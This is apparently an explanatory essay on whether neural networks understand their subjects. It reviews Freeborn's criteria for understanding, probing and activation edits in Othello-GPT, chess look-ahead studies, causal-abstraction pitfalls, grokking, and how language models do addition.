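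For the points network, the target is the NHL standings and the property is a team's points total. M is the formula in the parameters. The bridge principles include the conventions that the first input is the number of wins and that the output is a number of points. Bridge principles count as part of the system only if its makers fix them in advance and they operate automatically. Otherwise an observer could come up with a flattering interpretation afterwards and attribute it to the system. For the same reason, a fact that researchers extract with a probe doesn't count as something the system worked out.

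Freeborn offers two checks for memorisation. The first is to change the situation in ways that shouldn't affect p and see whether the answer stays roughly the same. In symbols,

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)),

where ω is a situation, π is such a change, and p̂ is the system's answer. One such change is an extra regulation loss, which leaves the points rule's answer alone but alters the full-season formula's. With a language model, a tester could rename the teams or list the results in a different order. The other check is compression: a system that has found a pattern shouldn't need more storage in proportion to the number of examples.

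Both checks allow for degrees, since a system understands more if it compresses more of the target's structure and if its answers stay correct under a wider range of changes. The system doesn't have to put what it understands into words. Honeybees returning from flowers dance in a way that encodes the direction and distance to the flowers, and other bees in effect average several dances before flying out. No single bee could do the trigonometry, but Freeborn treats the colony as having a spatial model.

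### A surface with one hole

Freeborn's simplest example is a network that learns the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus consists of the points where

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49

equals zero. F is negative inside the dough and positive outside it. At (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, it is −0.49, and at (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the hole, it is 3.51.

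Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on the value of F at 262,144 points on a regular grid. The training data contained no statement about holes. Freeborn then built a surface of small triangles where the trained network's output was zero. For any such closed surface in one piece, the number of corners minus edges plus triangles is 2 if it has no holes, like a sphere, and 0 if it has one. The total for this surface was 0, so it had one hole. The network had learned only local values, but these formed a surface with the right overall shape, and Freeborn concludes that the network had a structural understanding of the hole.

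That conclusion is generous. The training points were about 0.11 apart and the dough was 1.4 thick, so joining up the original values directly would also have produced a surface with one hole. The network adds compression, with about one parameter for every 58 values. It is also unclear whether the system found the hole itself. The network outputs one number for each point, and another procedure builds the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn describes the building step in one place as the investigator's tool and in another as part of the system. The system derives the property itself, as the condition requires, only under the second description.

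A second example shows how much what a system learns depends on its design. Freeborn used Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars to train two versions of an imaginary seventeenth-century computer. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured the rhythm of the planet's apparent motion, but the shape of the orbit could not be read from it. The other could choose only among elliptical orbits. It put the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at about 0.096, compared with the modern figure of about 0.093. Freeborn admits that this second version had much of Kepler's insight built in.

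### Real but fractured

Freeborn thinks that networks often do understand parts of their subjects, but that their understanding is usually fractured. It consists of many pieces that each work for some cases, where a scientist would hope for a few principles that cover them all. Freeborn describes five forms of this:

- The quantities inside the network don't match the natural variables of the subject. A network might predict standings well without any one activation for the number of games played.
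- The network has a patchwork of methods that can't be reduced to a small set of principles.
- A trivial change to the input can move it from one piece to another, so the answer changes although nothing relevant has.
- Some pieces depend on regularities found only in the training data, such as the 82-game season.
- The network mixes different properties together in the same activations, which makes it hard to reuse one without the others.

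Freeborn makes this more exact with a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the others, while in what Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory it does not. Suppose a network gives the right total for a 46-22-8 team. This result is a good reason to expect the right total for a 50-23-8 team if one circuit calculates every total, but no reason if the network has a separate piece for each.

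Training tends to produce patchworks because large networks have the capacity to store them and gradient descent often finds them first. Once a patchwork has made the loss low enough, nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to reorganise. The network may reorganise if engineers penalise large weights and the subject has a simple rule.

This would explain why a network can succeed at something hard and fail at something easy. People find a task hard when it takes long training or a lot of working memory, whereas a fractured network tends to fail when no reliable piece covers the task. Analysts have written at length about hockey's neutral-zone trap, a defensive system that takes players years to learn, so a network might explain it well. The same network might get the standings wrong in an invented league with simple rules. A person who can explain the trap can easily add up points,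 but in the network the two abilities may be unrelated.

Freeborn offers this only as one possible cause of networks' uneven performance. The hypothesis implies that there are boundaries between the pieces but not where they are, so an isolated failure is weak evidence for it. Freeborn acknowledges that people's understanding is often piecemeal too. For example, someone who catches a ball easily on Earth would probably miss it on the Moon. Freeborn also doesn't apply the account to what language models know. That would require asking separately whether they understand language and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

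### Whether this makes the question too easy

A critic could object that these conditions are so weak that almost anything meets them. The points network meets all four with two non-zero parameters, and a thermostat arguably meets them for the temperature of a room. If everything understands a little, it is hardly worth debating whether a language model does.

Freeborn answers that the definition is deliberately minimal, so that people who disagree can measure the same thing. Asking whether a system understands then means asking which property it can work out, and under which changes. The three ways of getting the points table right illustrate this.

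| Question | Stored table | Full-season formula | Points rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this team's total after 82 games? | right | right | right |
| What if one of its regulation losses had come in overtime? | right | right | right |
| What is its total after ten games? | no answer | wrong | right |
| What if a win earned three points? | no way to ask | no way to ask | no way to ask |

Even the network with the correct rule understands only a little about points systems, because it has no input for a different rule. A language model can at least accept the last question as input. Sceptics and defenders disagree about how well it would do on a long series of such questions, which a test would show.

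This doesn't help with every dispute, since no row of the table would persuade Searle. The degrees also don't form a single scale, because one network may cope with more leagues and another with more kinds of question about a single league. Freeborn accepts that the tester's interests determine which changes should leave the answer the same. A tester who chooses those changes after seeing the results can make a network look as good or as bad as they like.

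If networks' understanding is fractured, tests designed for people will also mislead. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. A law graduate's high score is good evidence of other legal abilities, because people who have one of these abilities usually have the others. A network with the same score may lack them, so its score supports a narrower conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands points systems would therefore learn more from one question about each of twenty invented leagues than from twenty questions about the NHL.

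## Testing for an internal model in a network trained on Othello

Andrew Ng's main evidence that language models understand the world was a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and Beckmann and Queloz rely on the same network. Othello suits this research because a short program can calculate the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare the true board with what they find inside the network. They can't do this for everything a hockey report describes.

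In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The four central squares start with two black and two white discs, which leaves 60 squares to play on. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose a game begins with Black playing E3, White D3 and Black C5, where letters stand for columns and numbers for rows. White's move traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white, and Black's second move traps it again and turns it back to black. D4 has changed colour twice, although it never appears in the list of moves, and White's next legal moves depend on its colour.

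### Learning from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games, each a list of legal but otherwise random moves. The network, which they called Othello-GPT, received each move only as an arbitrary label for the square played. Nothing in its input indicated that B4 was next to C4, that there was a board, or that two players were taking turns. Its only task was to predict the next label.

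On new games, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%.

Memorisation can't explain these results. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the network had never seen the missing games' sequences of moves.

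### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. For each square, a probe took the 512 activations that a layer produced after the latest move and classified the square as black, white or empty. They first used linear probes, which compute one weighted sum for each possible answer. These got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on an untrained network. When they added a hidden layer to the probes, the error rate fell to 1.7% at the network's best layer.

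This evidence was weaker than it seemed. It didn't convince Melanie Mitchell, who explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the activations might have contained only a compressed list of the moves so far. A powerful enough probe, trained on the correct boards, could have worked out the position from that list by itself.

Researchers who study language had already met this problem. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a hockey team plays in the NHL's Eastern or Western Conference. The model might have a feature for conferences, or the probe might have learned to identify each of the 32 teams and memorised its conference. We can check by assigning each team to a conference by coin toss and training the same kind of probe on these random assignments. The model can't have a feature for them, so if the new probe learns them just as well, the first probe's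 success is little evidence that the model has a feature for the real conferences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this check, which they call a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and for the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

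*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses this definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving every word a single fixed label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for the control task would just memorise the vocabulary, so the two scores partly measure different skills.

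Li and colleagues also tested the probes on an untrained network, for a similar purpose. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about the moves, but the more powerful probes still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so they couldn't accurately compute the board from just any record of the game. Training might still have made the moves easier to decode without producing a representation of the board, so Li and colleagues needed a different kind of test.

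### Editing the board

We can test whether the network uses the information a probe reads by changing the network's activations and checking its predictions. After E3, D3 and C5, the disc on D4 is black, and White's legal moves are D6, F3 and F5. If D4 were white instead, B6, F2, F4 and F6 would also be legal. We therefore change the activations until the probe reports a white disc on D4. If the network uses an internal representation of the board, it should then predict all seven moves. If the probe merely found a pattern that the network ignores, the predictions should stay much the same.

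Li and colleagues made such edits with gradient descent. Training adjusts a network's parameters, but here they left every parameter alone and adjusted the activations x:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's loss when the edited board counts as the correct answer, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

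They scored each edit by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 is about six wrong moves per 100 positions.

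Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach. The network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. This result is more impressive because the network could not have learned what to predict on those boards by remembering similar games.

### Mine and yours

The poor results from linear probes depended on how researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

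| Way of reading the board | Squares right, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Guess the square's most common state at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

On every turn, the network has to find lines of enemy discs that the current player can trap, and this task is the same whichever player is Black. To convert "mine" into "black", a probe has to reverse its output on every second move, and a single weighted sum can't do that.

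A language model that reads a hockey play-by-play might similarly track whether the team with the puck is winning. A linear probe trained to detect whether Boston was winning could then fail even if the model always tracked the score correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an internal model.

Probe accuracy should also be compared with a suitable baseline, because many squares are easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the Othello probes against an estimate of the accuracy possible from knowing only where the players had placed discs, ignoring every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white scored below this estimate. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the estimate and a perfect score, so the network's activations must reflect the changes of colour.

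The new code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. The edited network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for an unedited network. They could also erase a disc, and those edits averaged 0.02 errors. Mitchell found this study much more persuasive, particularly after she and some collaborators tried to disprove its claims and failed.

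### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for representation in a language model, similar to those philosophers apply to the frog's brain state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarizes them: a pattern of activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

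Othello-GPT clearly meets the condition about information, because the linear probes work on games they weren't trained on.

The edits show that the network also uses the information, though perhaps not for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may rely partly on simpler clues. Editing its internal board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to combine the board with at least one shortcut.

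It is harder to establish whether the network's internal board can be wrong. When researchers edit that board, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board rather than in the real game, but the researchers introduced that error. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that training on legal moves gives the network a standard of success. If it does, a wrong board that arose without an edit could count as a mistake.

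Millière and Buckner describe a test that uses a model's mistakes. If a language model writes "are" where it should write "is", researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural. They can then change the activations so that the probe reads a singular subject, and see whether the model now writes "is". The same test would work for Othello. Li and colleagues' 3.8 million test games contain more than 200 million moves, so an error rate of 0.01% should yield roughly 20,000 illegal predictions to examine.

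Some philosophers would drop the condition about error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so the criteria for recognising representations don't need to include misrepresentation. On that view, the existing evidence is enough.

### Many small rules

The edits show that the network uses a board but not how it works out the position. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by student researchers, found that the network seems to combine many rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule doesn't check who owned the discs before the move, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other parts of the network respond mainly to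 how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

The network also finds legal moves by detecting small patterns separately. A move is legal when a straight line of enemy discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own discs, and the board has 1,036 such patterns. In three of the later layers, the students found individual neurons that almost perfectly detected 75.2% of these patterns.

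The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned only a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact procedure. They didn't deny that it had an internal model of the board, and they hoped that rebuilding the network by hand from such heuristics would provide more evidence that it computes the state of the board.

Mitchell thinks this discovery greatly weakens the case for a world model. She accepts that the network's internal board is causal and relevant to its task, but she expects a world model also to be abstract and easy to use. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions with a complicated system of circles upon circles. In her view, a network with a real grasp of Othello would be easier to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

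Readers of the students' report replied that a network with this design may have no tidier option. The obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't work out each board from the finished previous one, because that board is ready only in a late layer, after the early layers have run. It has to do much of the work in parallel, with provisional answers. Even a neat computer program for finding legal moves would look like a mass of separate checks to someone who could see only what the processor was doing.

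This reply explains why the network looks untidy but doesn't show that its rules form a general method. Mitchell's example doesn't rule this out, because Othello-GPT has no labels for the extra squares on a larger board and so can't be tested on them, just as the points network can't be tested on a league with a different rule. A network that correctly detected all 1,036 patterns would find every legal move on an ordinary board, so the list isn't really a rule of thumb, although it wouldn't cover a ten-by-ten board, which has 2,256 patterns.

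Much of the disagreement is about two different questions: whether Othello-GPT has an internal board, and how it computes one. If the network's record of the board is nearly always right and the network relies on it to predict moves, then it has an internal board, even if it builds that board by combining many narrow heuristics. The heuristics do give a reason to expect the board to be wrong in unusual positions, where some of them will mislead.

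Millière and Buckner consider whether Othello-GPT has a world model under three definitions. It seems to them a clear example under the minimal definition, since its activations mirror the board and its success depends on those activations. It may not meet a stricter definition, which requires one coherent account of the whole domain. A third definition requires the network to use its model of the board to try out future moves, and they see no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

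### Newer work on Othello and chess

More recent work has found evidence for both an internal board and local rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features, so the original result was not peculiar to one network. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that Othello-GPT's early layers capture fixed facts, such as where the edges are, while deeper layers track the changing discs.

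In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of one layer consists of simple rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of questions such as whether D1 is "theirs" and whether C0 is empty. In the layer they call layer 5, these trees accurately described 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

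They also tested individual patterns. For each of 48 squares away from the centre, they switched off the neurons that were supposed to detect one line that made a move there legal. The move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with that line, and in 7.9% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons matter for the patterns they detect, but the network usually kept predicting the move without them, so it must have other ways of finding it.

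Some of these may be more general. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar that found circuits for carrying changes in a disc's ownership from one move to the next, and they don't class these circuits as local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules that check one direction for a certain number of "mine" discs followed by one of "yours". Othello's own rule for which discs change colour is the same, except that it applies to any direction and any number of discs.

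Chess networks allow a test of planning that Othello-GPT can't provide. Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, so it didn't need to look ahead, whereas the chess program Leela Chess Zero plays to win. One of Leela's networks, with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters, receives the current position and the previous seven as input, so finding the board in its activations would not be surprising. Researchers instead test whether it represents positions that haven't happened yet.

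In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead. The network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, without a separate program searching possible continuations, but its activations contain information about later moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

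Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network acts on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same network and concluded that preferences learned in training can override its look-ahead. Finding a circuit for planning is therefore not enough to show that a network plans well. Researchers also need to know how much that circuit contributes to the final move.

In the newest of these studies, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to describe Leela's calculation more fully. They replaced parts of the network with simpler components in which only a few features are active at a time. This let them follow paths through the network that corresponded to tactical considerations, which they confirmed with interventions. They also found that the network evaluates several lines of reasoning in parallel.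 This resembles the Othello network, in which many calculations contribute to the answer at once.

### When any algorithm fits

An intervention can also mislead if researchers have too much freedom in deciding which activations represent what. In a common method, researchers start by proposing an algorithm. For example, the algorithm for a hockey team's points might double the team's wins (2W) and then add its overtime losses (O). Researchers run the network on two teams' records and replace the activations that supposedly hold 2W for the second team with those from the first. If the network then outputs twice the first team's wins plus the second team's overtime losses, it has behaved as the algorithm would. Researchers call a close match of this kind a causal abstraction.

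A single neuron rarely holds a quantity like 2W, so researchers train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert the result back. Most have used linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions, the most important being that no layer loses information about the input. The activations then identify the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate any quantity the algorithm needs and place it in the chosen coordinates. The proof also assumes that every layer could produce every possible output, that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps, and that the set of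 inputs is countable, as the set of all possible texts is.

For example, a researcher could match a large network trained only on full NHL seasons equally well to the points rule and to the full-season formula, since both give the right total for every full season. A perfect match would therefore not help predict the network's output for a team that had played ten games.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracked the order in which the names appeared. With a complicated map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The algorithm also matched two small trained models that couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect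 only in a fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. In a different task, even the complicated maps matched one of the proposed algorithms only about half the time, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too weak. But the language-model results held on examples the map wasn't trained on, so ordinary testing on new data doesn't remove the problem.

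They call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps a dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other form, but unrestricted maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

This objection applies much less to the Othello edits. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's outputs match the algorithm, so the training partly produced the match. The Othello researchers trained their probes only to read the board, not to produce the right moves after an edit. They chose which layers to edit and how strongly, but those choices could hardly produce correct moves for 1,000 different boards. Nanda and colleagues' edits also used the simplest kind of map.

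### What a positive result proves

Othello-GPT uses its internal record of the board to predict moves. Sceptics who think a network's patterns don't match its subject would expect it to make little use of such a record, even if a probe could read the board from it. The result shows that a network trained only to predict the next item in a list can develop and use a record of something the list doesn't include. Researchers no longer have to infer this from the network's success or from arguments about compression.

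The result doesn't show that the network computes the board state by a general method, that its representation of the board explains every prediction, or that it would use that representation when trained on a new task. Later experiments have tested the last of these separately.

The Othello network is also limited evidence about large language models. Othello's rules fix the position completely once the moves are known, and the network had 20 million training games and about 25 million parameters for this one subject. The students who found the heuristics worried that the network had far more capacity than the game requires, which may have led it to store so many small rules. A language model has to learn hockey along with everything else people write about, and the reports it learns from leave out most of what happens on the ice.

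To get a comparable result for hockey, researchers would first train a linear probe to predict the score from a model's activations, using some match reports for training and others for testing. The probe should do much better than a guess based on the nearby words, and much better than the same probe on an untrained model. The researchers would then reverse the score in the activations, without training the edit on the model's answers, and check whether everything that depends on the score changed to match. If only the next mention of the score changed, the edited feature would be one that helps the model write a number rather than a record of the game.

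## Whether networks learn the rules of arithmetic

Researchers could argue about how Othello-GPT computed the state of its board partly because nobody can test it on every possible game. Arithmetic is a cleaner case because people know the rules exactly and, for small numbers, can test a network on every possible sum.

Much of the research concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around after reaching a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

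### Memorising first and generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching a fixed modulus. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, the network trained on half of the equations for division with a modulus of 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps but showed very little ability to answer the others until about step 100,000. By around a million steps, it answered those almost perfectly too.

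Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Longer training doesn't always produce a rule. On a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks didn't generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. The delay also tended to disappear when the networks were trained on more of the table, with accuracy on seen and unseen equations rising together.

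### Adding by turning a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The wrapping takes no extra step, because 420 and 60 degrees point in the same direction.

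The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle. It combines the two numbers according to these identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

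The network then scores every possible answer C by cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87 on a 12-hour clock and 0.998 on a clock with 113 positions, so a small error could make the network choose a wrong answer. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. For example, a second 12-hour clock might turn 150 degrees each hour instead of 30.

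| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the ordinary clock | Score on the faster clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. In Nanda and colleagues' network, adding 1 turned the hands of its five clocks by about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees.

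### How Nanda and colleagues checked the method

The first evidence came from the network's parameters. The network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a mixture of waves with 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

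They also looked for the identities themselves. For one of the clocks, the activations that should have held cos(A + B) contained 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B. The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these have opposite signs and are nearly equal in size.

Finally, they removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions in the activations that carried the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

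These checks also showed that the network was learning the clock method during the long delay. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the sums it had seen, and removing the five frequencies didn't hurt its answers to them. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on those frequencies more and more, even for sums it had already memorised. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low throughout this period and jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers disappeared. A researcher who tested the network's answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the clock method was already in place.

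The networks grokked only with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, or a similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters to store more sums, while the clock needs parameters of the same size however many sums it covers. This is an instance of the compression argument. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on few enough examples.

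The sudden jump isn't itself a sign of insight. By controlling the size of the parameters at the start of training, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. The clock and the network's success on unseen pairs are better evidence that it learned a rule.

Freeborn repeated the experiment with 60% of the pairs and a slightly different network, and considers it his clearest example of a move from memorising to understanding. That seems right for this narrow subject. Turns of a circle combine exactly as numbers do in wrapping addition, so the network has the right structure as well as the right answers. But it has no input for the number 113 or for a different modulus. It also learned from nearly 4,000 sums and had nothing else to learn, whereas a language model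 learns arithmetic from scattered examples in text.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 70 billion parameters. To see which parts of a model mattered, they gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different problem. The circuit they found in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of the model's arithmetic performance and needed only about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer.

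Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, to particular remainders or digit patterns, or to two equal numbers. Each rule also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but more rules support the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

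They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Many answers stayed right, apparently because of the remaining rules. In Pythia-6.9B, they switched off the 25 neurons in each layer that matched each problem, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They also examined versions of Pythia saved earlier in training and found that its heuristics had built up steadily. They saw no sign of the change found in the grokking experiments, where a general method replaced an earlier one.

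Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a newer Llama model, Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles, a shape the paper calls a helix. The positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59, a model can start at the position for 36 on each circle and rotate by the angle for 59, on all the circles at once.

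| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is about 95 |

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting activations for the right one. The real activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. An approximation built from the helix's nine terms raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect. Layers 14 to 18 mostly built the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer.

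In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by building a more readable approximation of it out of 30 million features. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which indicated that the sum ended in 5. Together, these results give 95.

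The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like a sum. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so adding 36 gave a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A heuristic tied to the wording of arithmetic problems wouldn't have affected the year in a citation.

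Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small part of what the model does. The addition example is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but we can infer little from it about how often the model does so.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so their disagreement doesn't come only from using different models. Much of it seems to come from describing the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could get its input from the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to a range of sums could get its input from a circle with a longer period or from the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J varied with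 periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The helix is also consistent with the two paths in Claude. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so a slightly noisy reading gives a number's approximate size. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, so the last digit can still be read with the same amount of noise.

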